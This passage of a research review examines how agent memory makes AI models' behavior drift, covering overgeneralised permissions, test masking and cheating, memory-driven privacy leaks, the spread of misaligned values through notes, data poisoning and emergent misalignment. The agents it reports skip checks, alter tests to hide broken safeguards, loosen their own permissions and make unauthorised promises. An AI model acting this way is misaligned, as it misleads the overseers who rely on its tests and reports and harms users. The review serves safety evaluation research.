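| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

A single remark during a file clean-up changed Sonnet 4.6 from almost always asking to usually not asking, while Fable 5's behavior barely changed.

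Notes generally did more damage than transcripts because the agents rewrote a one-time request as a standing rule. Depending on the Claude model, 69% to 94% of notes stated such a rule. Liang and colleagues also rated each note's permissions on a five-level scale, from one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. On this scale, 93% of notes permitted more than the user had, by about two levels on average.

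A laboratory cannot reliably find the dangerous notes by reading them, because notes in the lower levels of the scale still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for notes at the top level. GPT-5.6's notes raised its rate of unsafe actions even though only 15% of them contained a standing rule. The transcripts also had an effect, although they recorded exactly what the user had said and when. An agent can therefore overgeneralise either when it writes a memory or when it reads one.

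Some of these results look like changes in what the agent permits. The chores all involved code, but the notes affected everyday requests about as much. In another 100 scenarios, the agent had no user to ask but could run an optional check. Notes suppressed that check too, although the user had only asked not to be interrupted. When the user said "you should prioritize speed here", the models recorded speed as a lasting goal in 77% to 99% of their notes, and only 32 of 575 notes tied it to the task at hand.

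The models' standards of judgement also changed. After a user had asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred that user's weaker poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. After a user had complained about uncritical feedback, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. The weights stayed the same in all these experiments, so the change lasts only as long as the note does, but it still counts as a lasting value change if the note survives.

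None of the messages that caused these changes is especially rare. If the office agent's users tell it daily to stop asking questions, a run of 3,000 interactions contains about three such remarks, and a laboratory that draws its tasks from real use doesn't need to oversample them. If users say it once every two months, the short run will probably contain none. Liang and colleagues show that one session can change an agent, but whether a compressed run would miss that session depends on how often users send such messages.

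### One session or several

Another experiment varied the number of sessions. In each session, the agent found a small, correct, read-only function with an outdated test, so the right repair was to update the test. The agent kept its own note as it went, and often ended up with a rule such as "when a test disagrees, update the test".

The agent then faces 50 cases where the situation is reversed, so the test is right and fails because a safeguard is broken. In one case, a permission check gives an unknown role administrator rights. The agent should leave the test alone and report the problem. Liang and colleagues counted how often it instead altered the test to hide the defect, a form of cheating they call masking.

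| Model | No memory | 1 session | 5 sessions | 10 sessions | 15 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 52.0% | 78.5% | 78.0% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 54.2% | 80.7% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 10.5% | 69.8% | 76.8% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 41.2% | 17.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 8.0% |

After one session, both Sonnet models masked more than half of the defects. Opus 4.7 behaved the same after one session as it did with no memory, but after five sessions it masked 70% of defects. Perhaps repeated repairs look like a policy rather than an isolated incident, although the experiment didn't test this explanation. So a single experience can be enough to change one model, while another changes only after several of the same kind.

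The figures for Opus 4.8 rise and then fall, but this may be mostly noise. Each of the four columns with memory is based on 600 episodes, but these came from only six notes per model. If each note either always led to masking or never did, the standard error of a rate near 40% would be about 20 percentage points, and the difference between 41.2% and 17.8% could easily be due to chance. The jump for the Sonnet models is much too large to explain this way.

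Newer models still have the problem. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, a model can pass only by cheating. Ten sessions of legitimate test repair raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, the largest increase of any model, even though notes had affected it much less in the confirmation experiment. Fable 5's rate rose from 18% to 19% with unfinished runs counted as honest, but from 22% to 34% among finished runs. In the masking experiment, a safety filter ended 39% of Fable 5's sessions with notes, and Liang and colleagues counted these as not masking. Without them, its masking rate after ten sessions is 8.7% rather than 5.3%.

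These rates don't predict what would happen in deployment. Liang and colleagues scripted the formation sessions and chose later tasks in which following the memory would be a mistake. In real use, when a user says "no need to check with me," the user is probably right for most of the tasks that follow.

The agent's memory was also unrealistically small. It usually held one note, which the software showed to the model at the start of the next session. To see whether other content would weaken the effect, the researchers started some agents with a user profile that filled most of the file and covered harmless interests such as gardening. This changed the unsafe-action rate by at most five percentage points. With a longer profile of about 2,300 characters, Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 80% to 53% because the model wrote fewer standing rules, though the rules it did write were as harmful as before.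 Even the longer profile is less than a page, whereas an office agent would have months of notes.

Also, nothing happened between the note and the test. In deployment, a rule would have to survive every later edit of the notes. Suppose the office agent tidies its memory once a week for 26 weeks. A rule with a 99% chance of surviving each tidy-up has a 77% chance of lasting six months, but a rule with a 90% chance each time has only a 6% chance. There is no published evidence on which survival rate is closer to the truth, though the rate probably affects the six-month forecast more than anything in the table.

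### Rates that rise with history

There is also good evidence that slow accumulation changes an agent. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent becomes less safe as harmless memories pile up. In one of their examples, an assistant in a medical practice has stored one patient's diabetes treatment. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant includes details from the first patient's record in its reply.

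A rise in violations over a long run can mislead, because the agent's work may have become riskier while the agent itself stayed the same. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave an agent 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, in the order they had arrived between January 2000 and August 2001. Violations mounted for the agent with memory, but also for one without it, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive as the company approached collapse. A laboratory that replays real logs at natural rates can mistake riskier work for a change in the agent unless it also runs a memoryless agent.

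The researchers kept the test questions fixed as the agent's memory grew. They reset the agent, fed it the first 200 interactions of a history, and saved its memory. Then they asked it 40 questions, or probes, without letting it store anything from them. They repeated this with the same probes after 400 interactions, 600, and so on. They also gave each probe to the same model with no memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved.

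The study tested eight memory designs on Enron mailboxes and on two synthetic histories of about 4,000 interactions each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. Violation rates generally rose as the history grew. On the synthetic histories, they reached roughly 30% to 50% for designs that keep memories for a long time and search all of them, but stayed flat, often between 10% and 20%, for a design that favours recent material. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower but followed the same pattern.

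The researchers then shuffled the history, first in blocks of 50 interactions and then with every interaction shuffled individually. The upward trend mostly survived both shuffles, so it depends more on what is in the memory than on the order in which it arrived. The main exception was MemTree, which arranges memories in a tree as they come in. Its violation rate dropped substantially when interactions were shuffled individually.

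The level of these rates depends heavily on the choice of probes. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used a random sample of harmless requests and a violation-prone set of harmless requests that had led to a violation with at least one memory design in a pilot run. Suppose that 20 out of every 1,000 requests can go wrong, and that a longer history raises their failure rate from 10% to 40%. Probes drawn only from those 20 would show that full rise, while a random sample would show a rise from 0.2% to 0.8%. Both would show that the risk has quadrupled, but the rates from the selected probes would be fifty times too high as estimates of what users would see. In the study, the random sample showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

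The automated judge raised the figures further. A human checked 855 pairs of replies and agreed with only 81 of the judge's 161 findings of a memory-induced violation. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's mistakes raise the whole curve evenly and can't create a trend. This is plausible for most of them, but the judge often mistook a user's own record for somebody else's. It can do so only if the memory contains such a record, which becomes more likely as the history grows.

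Most of the failures were memory errors. The agents revealed one person's details to another, used an address the user had already corrected, or merged separate facts into a false one. Some made promises they had no authority to make, which is closer to a change in what an agent permits itself to do. Still, the study provides much better evidence that errors accumulate than that changes in values do.

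### Single items behind a rising curve

A rising curve doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is changing gradually. In the framework that Al-Tawaha and colleagues use, every memory-induced violation requires at least one retrieved item that shouldn't influence the reply. Suppose each interaction has a probability $p$ of leaving behind an item that would spoil the answer to a particular probe. After $n$ interactions, the chance that the memory contains at least one such item is

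$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 1/5,000, this is about 4% after 200 interactions and 55% after 4,000. The curve climbs steadily even though a single item causes each failure and nothing else about the agent has changed. Shuffling can't rule this out, because the item stays in memory wherever it appeared in the sequence. A better test would delete the retrieved item and repeat the request, much as *DriftGuard* rewrites one memory at a time. If the violation disappears, that item was necessary for it.

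If single items cause the damage, the developer can look for them and remove them. Deleting any one note will achieve little if the damage comes from accumulated experience.

A second experiment by Al-Tawaha and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. They tested 20 ordinary developer tasks, such as running a health check on a server, on OpenClaw and a similar platform called SecLaw. The agent had already saved a note on how to do each task, and following the note carelessly would expose a password. The researchers kept each note unchanged and added 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless developer work around it.

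The agents exposed passwords more often as the harmless material grew, in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest increase and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw. None of the agents pointed out the problem. The danger came from one note, but the agents acted on that note more often when there was more ordinary work around it.

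This seems to conflict with the finding in *OEP* that ordinary cases dilute misleading ones, but *OEP* examined an agent that was condensing its experience into lessons, and here the bad lesson already existed. The profile experiment by Liang and colleagues fits this pattern, at least for Sonnet 4.6, since extra material made the model less likely to write a rule but didn't weaken the rules it wrote. If this holds more widely, a compressed run, with so little ordinary work in memory, may overstate the chance that an event becomes a rule and understate the rule's later effect.

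### A few memories among many

A preference is closer to a value than a leaked record is. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that remember a user's habits in private life and apply them to unrelated professional work. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent later chooses a "quick" data check over a "comprehensive" one when it is about to merge a large product catalogue.

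Their benchmark has 105 such scenarios, covering five tendencies that include impatience, thrift and tolerance of risk. The researchers compared biased memories with neutral ones of similar length and detail, and measured what share of the important settings changed for the worse. Across eight models, 38% to 83% did with biased memories, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral ones.

In the 21 scenarios about impatience, Dabas and colleagues kept the number of memories fixed and varied the share that were biased. With no biased memories, both models tested changed about 7% of the settings for the worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose to 88% when a quarter of the memories were biased and was 89% when all of them were. GPT-5.4's rate rose gradually, reaching 31% when all the memories were biased.

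Gemini 3.1 Pro's behavior therefore changed almost like a switch flipping, while GPT-5.4's fit the accumulation view better. But a quarter is small only in the sense that it means one or two memories, since each scenario had five or six. The office agent would have thousands, and one impatient remark would be a tiny fraction of them. The share that matters is the one among the few memories that the software retrieves for a given task. A search for notes about "quick checks" could easily retrieve the one note about skimming novels and leave out thousands of others.

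Memory software can make this worse. Dabas and colleagues put the biased preferences into casual conversation and used three popular memory systems to select what to store. The systems often dropped the personal context and stored the preference as a general instruction. Liang and colleagues found the same loss of scope in notes that the agents wrote themselves.

The researchers also examined the internal activations of one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Biased memories shifted the activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be impatient or thrifty. Shifting them in the opposite direction restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. A fact about the user apparently affected the model as an order would. This is therefore better evidence about values than a leaked address would be, although the tendency came from text in the prompt and the model itself did not change.

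The benchmark measures how susceptible models are in the worst case. An automated process revised each scenario up to four times to produce as much drift as possible, and the memories often shared words with the settings they influenced. When Dabas and colleagues swapped the memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4.

Two studies suggest that memories can also be harmful even when no single item is biased or hostile. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), ran OpenClaw through simulated 24-turn conversations about everyday tasks and scored the edits the agent made to its own files. A high score meant that the edits loosened permissions, widened the use of tools or removed checks. The study then added one malicious item to the same conversations. With GPT-5.4, the score was 5.47 for routine chats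 and averaged 5.54 with the malicious item. The malicious item raised the average score for two of four models and lowered it for the other two.

So an agent can loosen its own permissions without an attack. But the comparison doesn't show that this happens slowly, because all the conversations were about the same length and a single remark in each could have caused it. And the score measured what the agents wrote in their files, not what they did afterwards.

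*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* varied how many past experiences an agent retrieved from memory at once in a simulated household. Agents that retrieved more behaved less safely than those that retrieved one or three. Because each experience was harmless on its own, this is some of the clearest evidence that accumulation itself affects behavior. However, the effect depends on how many memories the agent reads at a time, and an agent could read that many after a week or after a year.

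### How a rare disposition could spread

Both sides may be partly right if a single event starts a change and accumulation then enlarges it. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mainly argues that long-term memory can make an initially rare disposition common. This might happen gradually or all at once.

The essay describes a hypothetical AI that occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it does nothing important about this, but once in a while it writes a striking note in a memory that later copies will read. The note makes those copies more likely to share the concern and write notes of their own. Goals that involve gaining long-term influence might spread especially well, because an AI with such a goal has a reason to pass it on.

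Tests before release could miss this for two reasons. The disposition might appear once in many thousands of sessions, so an audit of a few hundred would probably not include it. Even if a laboratory builds an artificial memory as large as the real one, it can't easily reproduce the long sequence of writing, reading and deleting that determined which notes survived. Matched branching avoids part of the second problem by starting from a real history, but only for histories as long as the laboratory has the resources to run.

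A simple model of spread helps to show what is at stake. Let $R$ be the average number of new notes of the same kind that each note causes before the agent deletes or forgets it. If $R$ is below 1, one original note leads to an average total of

$$\frac{1}{1-R}$$

notes, including itself. This is 2 when $R$ = 0.5 and 10 when $R$ = 0.9, and then the spread dies out. If $R$ is above 1, it can continue indefinitely, but often it won't. With $R$ = 1.2 and a Poisson number of new notes each time, about 69% of original notes still lead nowhere. A laboratory that plants one such note and sees nothing happen has therefore learned little. If it plants one in each of ten separate runs, there is a 98% chance that at least one of them takes off. This calculation assumes that the memory is large enough for notes not to compete for space.

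No one has measured $R$ for a value, but some experiments bear on the individual steps. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that agents tend to copy what they did in similar past tasks. If the earlier answer was wrong, the agent may repeat the mistake and store it again, so it can spread further. An agent that answered questions about health records was right 16.9% of the time with a fixed memory of 100 examples, 13.0% when it stored everything it did, and 38.9% when it stored only correct answers. These results concern task errors and are only weak evidence about values, but they do show that accumulation can make an agent better or worse depending on what it is allowed to keep.

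*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying et al., 2026) reports a test in which agents that did harm in at most 5% of normal tasks did so in 40% to 95% of cases when they inherited unsafe work already in progress. An agent that rarely starts something harmful can therefore still be quite likely to continue it. The researchers supplied the unsafe work, so they didn't measure how often it would arise or whether it would spread from one agent to the next.

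Redwood's essay calls the risk speculative and says there are no clear examples of it. A commenter gave a good reason to doubt the more alarming version. The selection of text notes during deployment is probably weaker than selection during training, so if training hasn't made a model scheme for power, notes read by the same unchanged model probably won't either. On this view, laziness and cheating on tests would spread first, which is roughly what Liang and colleagues found. A reply argued that a deployed AI works on lasting projects, where long-term thinking is more natural, and that a very ambitious task could prompt dangerous goals that never came up in training. The commenter conceded that non-text memory might be more dangerous.

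Redwood Research's follow-up, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, describes one real case. For a time, xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X, which the essay attributes to a trait that spread during deployment through public posts. The essay still calls consistent hostile behaviour quite unlikely with current models, because they are unreliable, bad at hiding what they do and poor at long-term planning. The Grok case shows that an odd trait can spread through text that a model reads, but it is much weaker evidence that a hidden, long-term goal would spread the same way.

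### Where the memory goes

Much of the disagreement depends on which memories an agent reads again. Suppose a manager once tells the office agent that it doesn't need to check a payment. If the agent writes this in a file that the software loads at the start of every session, it will see the remark in every session for the rest of the six months. If the remark goes into a daily log that the software loads for two days, the agent will automatically see it for about 1% of that time. If it goes into a searchable store, the agent can retrieve it at any point, but only when a later request resembles it.

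An agent with a file that is always in view is therefore the most exposed to single events, and developers can learn a good deal about it from a test with one injected event. Testing an agent with a searchable store requires a long history, because the risk grows with the number of old items that a new request might retrieve. If memory is limited to recent material, the effects of both single events and slow accumulation fade fairly quickly, although two events close together could still reinforce each other. If the developer also trains the model on its experience, deleting a note from memory does not remove the note's influence, because the weights have changed too.

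Summaries can also introduce errors. In one example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, the error took two events, neither of which was enough alone. An agent had read two authorised emails, one offering an employee £15,000 in severance and the other offering a colleague £25,000, and summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

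Many real agents, including those built on OpenClaw, combine these designs and decide where to write. The manager's remark could affect every later payment or lose its effect within two days, depending on which file the agent happened to save it in. To learn how an agent responds to such a remark, a laboratory has to repeat the same event many times and record where each copy of the agent saved it.

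## How oversampling changes what an agent learns

A laboratory can safely give the same event to many copies of an agent, because each copy encounters it only once. But oversampling often puts several events into one agent's history, and the agent learns from all of them. Supporters of importance sampling answer that weighting whole runs corrects for this, since runs with improbable histories then count for almost nothing. Critics object that the weights correct only the experimenter's average across runs. If an agent went through three crises in three days, it wrote its notes under those conditions, and reweighting cannot recover what it would have written if the crises had come two months apart.

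Both sides are right, but about runs of different lengths. If each event has a 20% chance of changing the office agent, about 96% of the weighted estimate for a three-day run comes from runs with exactly one event, so agents with crowded histories hardly affect it. A six-month forecast, though, depends on how agents respond to several events, and the only test runs with several events place them close together. The forecast therefore includes any effect that crowding has on the agent.

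### Repetition without routine

Suppose a manager tells the office agent three times to skip a check. If the requests come two months apart, the agent may treat each one as an exception with its own excuse, such as a supplier's deadline, whereas three requests in three days look like company policy. Claude Opus 4.7 behaved normally after one session of legitimate test repair and badly after five, but every session was of the same kind, so we can't tell from the experiment whether five such sessions scattered through a year of other work would have had the same effect.

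A short run also raises the measured effect by making the pattern easier to see, because one event is often still in the agent's recent logs when the next arrives. If those logs cover about 2,000 interactions, the chance of this is 86% at one event per 1,000 interactions, but only 3.3% at the natural density.

The missing routine work pushes it up further if routine work wears an event's influence away. In a simple model, each event adds 1 to the pressure on the agent to change, and this pressure halves after every $H$ ordinary interactions. If $n$ events arrive $g$ interactions apart, the pressure just after the last one is

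$$S = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} 2^{-jg/H}$$

The table gives this peak for three events.

| Half-life of an event's influence | Events 60,000 interactions apart | Events 1,000 interactions apart |
|---|---|---|
| 100 interactions | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 interactions | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 10,000 interactions | 1.02 | 2.80 |
| 60,000 interactions | 1.75 | 2.97 |
| Never fades | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Suppose the agent changes once the pressure reaches 2. If influence has a half-life of 10,000 interactions, the third event changes the agent in the compressed run, but the pressure on the deployed agent never gets close to 2. The distortion disappears if influence fades almost immediately or not at all, so it matters most for half-lives in between. Nobody knows what half-lives real agents have.

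An experiment with image classifiers shows how strongly newer material can displace older material. Mouchon (2026), in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, taught a system 1,000 classes of image in 50 successive groups and then tested it on the oldest ones. When the system rehearsed everything in its store, it retained 83.7% of the oldest classes. When it rehearsed only the last five groups, it retained 41.2%, less than the roughly 66% it retained with no rehearsal. An office agent trained mainly on its recent work would probably forget an old crisis in a similar way, but a three-day run would end while the crisis was still recent.

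### Memories that store surprises

Some memory systems keep only what surprises the model, and for these, repetition can push the measured effect down. Han (2026), in *Memory Depth, Not Memory Access*, built one that writes selected experiences into a small set of extra model weights. For each event $t$, the system computes a surprise score $s_t$, which is high if the model found the text improbable, and a relevance score $v_t$, which is high if the event resembles the user's lasting goals and preferences. It combines them as

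$$g_t = \sigma\big(k_s(s_t-\tau_s)\big)\cdot\sigma\big(k_v(v_t-\tau_v)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. $\tau_s$ and $\tau_v$ are thresholds, and $k_s$ and $k_v$ determine how sharply the score changes around them. If $g_t$ is above 0.5, the system stores the event in a small buffer. Once the buffer is full, the system trains the extra weights on its contents and some events from earlier rounds.

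Han set $\tau_v$ to 0.5. Since neither factor can exceed 1, an event with a relevance of 0.5 or less can't enter the memory, however surprising it is. A bizarre crisis unrelated to the user's goals would not be stored, but a manager's request to pay a supplier faster might be.

Events that pass the surprise gate can have a lasting effect. Han gave the system synthetic histories of 200 events per user, cleared the model's context and checked whether it still favoured the user's goals. The small language model GPT-2 scored 0.90 with the surprise-gated memory and 0.39 with an ordinary searchable store, although the gated system had trained only two or three times per history. The effect didn't depend on having stored text in the context, so it is closer to a lasting value change than most results with notes.

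But each round of training also changes what will surprise the model next. On Mistral-7B, a larger model, Han varied the number of training steps per round. The system went through 3.8 rounds per user with five steps and 9.4 with a single step. Han attributes this to weak training, which left similar events surprising enough to pass the gate again. Training with a single step led to more rounds in all four repetitions, although the two smaller models showed no equally clear pattern.

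Suppose the office agent has such a memory, trains after every stored event, and meets three similar events with a relevance of 0.8, which gives each a relevance factor of 0.95. If the first event's surprise is 2 above the threshold, its score is 0.88 × 0.95 = 0.84, and the system stores it. If each round of training lowers the surprise of similar events by 1.2, the system stores the second event, which scores 0.66, but not the third, which scores 0.38. In a six-month deployment, training on other experiences might restore the surprise between events, and the system would store all three. The compressed run would then understate the effect. If the surprise never recovers, the deployed agent drops the third event too, and there is no distortion.

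Frequent events can also make each other less likely to be stored. *Endogenous and Exogenous Memory for World Action Models* (2026) describes a system that predicts video and chooses actions. The system stores an observation only if its surprise score exceeds a chosen quantile of past scores. If the office agent kept the top 0.1%, a run of 3,000 interactions would have room for about three memories. Most of the crises in a run with ten would therefore not be stored, whereas six months of work would leave room for about 180 memories. *Surprise-Gated Memory for Live Speaker Diarization* (2026), which applies a surprise gate to telling speakers apart, compares the gate's signal to the orienting response. This is an animal's reflex of attending to something new, and it weakens as the stimulus becomes familiar.

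Designers have good reason to use such gates. In Mouchon's experiment, storing only surprising examples halved the store's size with no measurable loss of retention. A laboratory that tests an agent of this kind can set the thresholds on ordinary work and freeze them before it adds any events. This keeps the thresholds from rising, but the model can still adapt to the events.

### Competition in a searchable memory

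A searchable memory is limited in a different way, because the software shows the model only a few results. Han's searchable store returned the three events most similar to the current request. Suppose one ordinary note in 10,000 matches a given payment better than the office agent's notes about a fraud do. After 3,000 interactions there are 0.3 better matches on average, so the fraud notes will probably fill the results. After 180,000 interactions there are 18 on average, and the fraud notes will hardly ever appear.

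Repeated events make this worse, because ten nearly identical notes about one fraudster's account number can take all three places and keep out the note with the supplier's real number. A compressed run therefore tends to overstate the influence of events on an agent that has to search its memory.

It may do the opposite when the agent already has a bad instruction in view, since agents acted on a careless note more often when it appeared among more ordinary work. These errors won't reliably cancel, and their balance will depend on the memory design, so a laboratory can't treat an oversampled run as a worst case. For example, an agent that looks safe after ten crises in three days may have stopped recording them.

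### Count or share in training data

When an agent trains on its own experience, a 60-fold rise in event density gives events 60 times their natural share of the training data. With batches of 32 interactions, six months of office work makes 5,625 batches, and three days makes 94. If each period contains three events, about three batches include an event in either case. A compressed run that keeps the event count should therefore give about the right result if learning depends on the number of events, but it overstates their effect if learning depends on their share of the data.

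In one setting, there is strong evidence that the number of examples matters more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents in training data to make models misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the largest saw more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack worked at every size with 250 planted documents, which made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. It did not work with 100. The number of planted examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, even when the researchers raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

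In work on emergent misalignment, by contrast, the proportion of bad data seems to matter. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this appeared when somewhere between 25% and 75% of the training data was malicious. In a GPT-4o experiment described in *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), at least half of the answers had to be correct before the model recovered its performance in the subject. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) frames its question as the proportion of incorrect data that a model can tolerate.

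But the first two of these results come from training sets of fixed size. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, every set had 6,000 examples, so raising the malicious share from 25% to 75% also raised the number of malicious examples from 1,500 to 4,500. We can't tell from this experiment whether the share or the number mattered.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, offer a way to reconcile the two lines of work. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation, then asked the models general questions unrelated to programming, each with and without an instruction to format the answer as code.

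| Model | General questions, any mix up to 90% insecure code | Code format, 20% insecure code | Code format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% misaligned | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The benign data removed almost all the misbehaviour from ordinary conversation but left much of it in contexts that resembled the bad examples. For GPT-4o in the code format, raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% made little difference. Some misalignment remained with only 5% insecure code. On some individual questions, though, the misalignment rate peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell.

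A likely explanation is that clean data corrects a model only in the situations it covers. Souly and colleagues' trigger phrase is absent from clean text, so adding more clean text does little to weaken the model's response to it. But training on ordinary conversation does teach a model how to behave in ordinary conversation. This suggests that the number of forged emails mainly determines how the office agent handles similar emails, while the mix of training data determines whether the change spreads to unrelated work.

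If so, a high density of crises is a smaller problem for an agent that trains on everything it does. Even with three crises in three days, 99.9% of its data is ordinary, and in these experiments 10% benign data was enough to hide nearly all of the broad effect. The problem is much worse for an agent that trains only on surprising experiences, because its gate discards the routine work and its training batches may consist mostly of crises.

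All these studies used far more than three bad examples, and most used hundreds or thousands. A laboratory can use them to judge whether the number or the share of bad examples is likely to matter, but not whether three events are enough to change an agent at all.

Packing events more densely can also weaken the effect of each one. When Souly and colleagues put planted examples into batches at densities of 10% to 50%, the models needed more of them at the higher densities. They hypothesise that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on the examples to learn the behaviour, and that packing the examples into fewer batches gives it fewer of those updates. This wouldn't matter at one event per 1,000 interactions, where two events rarely share a batch, but it could matter for an agent that trains on a small buffer of surprising experiences.

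Clean training after an event may not undo it either. Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and the planted behaviour slowly weakened. The speed differed between the original data mixtures, even though the attack had at first worked almost perfectly in all of them. Dubiński and colleagues followed the insecure code with training on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. The models then passed the standard questions but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled code. *Correct, Don't Delete* cites work by Rao and others in which a seemingly rapid recovery largely disappeared once the researchers compared answers of equal length.

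A laboratory that sees an agent return to normal in unrelated work should therefore also test it on tasks that resemble the event. For the office agent, that means sending more emails about suppliers' bank accounts after a long stretch of routine work.

A laboratory could directly test whether the number of events or their density matters by training copies of one agent on three sets of experience: three events among 3,000 interactions, three among 30,000, and thirty among 30,000. The number matters if the first two sets have the same effect, and the density matters if the first and third do. The larger sets take about ten days each to collect, but they can share the same ordinary work.

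### Putting the correction inside the learner

When an agent learns by updating numbers, the laboratory can offset oversampling by shrinking the effect of each oversampled event when the agent learns from it, instead of correcting the results after the run. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) applies this method to a learner that estimates the value of each situation, which is the total reward it can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less.

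Let $\epsilon$ be the true probability of a rare event at each step and $\hat\epsilon$ the higher probability in the simulator. Each step gets the weight

$$w = \begin{cases}\epsilon/\hat\epsilon & \text{if a rare event occurs}\\ (1-\epsilon)/(1-\hat\epsilon) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In its basic form, the learner then updates its estimate $V(s)$ for situation $s$:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\big[\,w\,(r+\gamma V(s')) - V(s)\,\big]$$

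Here $r$ is the reward it has just received, $s'$ is the next situation, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. Without $w$, this is the standard method, which moves each estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. Call that target $G$. If $G_E$ is its average after a rare event and $G_O$ its average otherwise, the average weighted target in the simulator is

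$$\hat\epsilon\,\frac{\epsilon}{\hat\epsilon}\,G_E + (1-\hat\epsilon)\,\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\hat\epsilon}\,G_O = \epsilon\,G_E + (1-\epsilon)\,G_O$$

The right-hand side is the average at natural rates. Suppose the office agent loses 60,000 points in a crisis and earns 10 in an ordinary interaction. At one crisis per 1,000 interactions, an uncorrected learner estimates an average of about −50 and learns to treat the job as a net loss. With a weight of 1/60 on each crisis, the average is about +9, as it would be in deployment.

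Frank and colleagues tested the method on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten North American cities, in which each link failed about once every 1,460 days. Their algorithm also set the failure rate based on how much failures contributed to the estimated value, and raised it to about one failure per link every 54 days. Its estimates converged quickly, while the standard method's estimates fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same value.

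The method assumes that the true event rate is known and that events occur independently of what the agent does. The second assumption fails if, for example, a fraudster returns after a successful theft. Frank and colleagues also kept the agent's way of acting fixed and estimated only how well it would do, whereas a test for lasting value change examines whether that way of acting changes.

Modern learning systems often store their experiences and train on them repeatedly. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, replay surprising experiences more often, where surprise is the gap between the learner's estimate and the target it is moving towards. They choose stored experience $i$ with probability

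$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the experience's priority, which grows with its surprise, and $\alpha$ (no longer the size of the update) sets how strongly priority counts. At $\alpha = 0$, every experience is equally likely. To correct for the extra replays, each update gets the weight

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of stored experiences and $\beta$ sets how much of the distortion to remove. If $\alpha$ is 1 and a crisis has sixty times the priority of an ordinary experience, the learner replays it sixty times as often. At $\beta = 1$ each replay counts one-sixtieth as much, so the crisis has no more total influence than any other experience. At $\beta = 0.4$ it still has almost twelve times as much. Schaul and colleagues start with a partial correction and raise $\beta$ to 1 by the end of training, because they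 expect a small bias to do little harm while the learner is still changing quickly.

Prioritised replay improved scores on 41 of 49 Atari games. At $\beta = 1$, its weights make everything in the store count equally. But if the store comes from an oversampled run with one crisis per 1,000 interactions, the learner still trains as though crises were that common. To match the deployment rate, the laboratory also needs to multiply each crisis's weight by 1/60, the weight that Frank and colleagues would give it. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the replay formulas to language models, where the same problem would arise.

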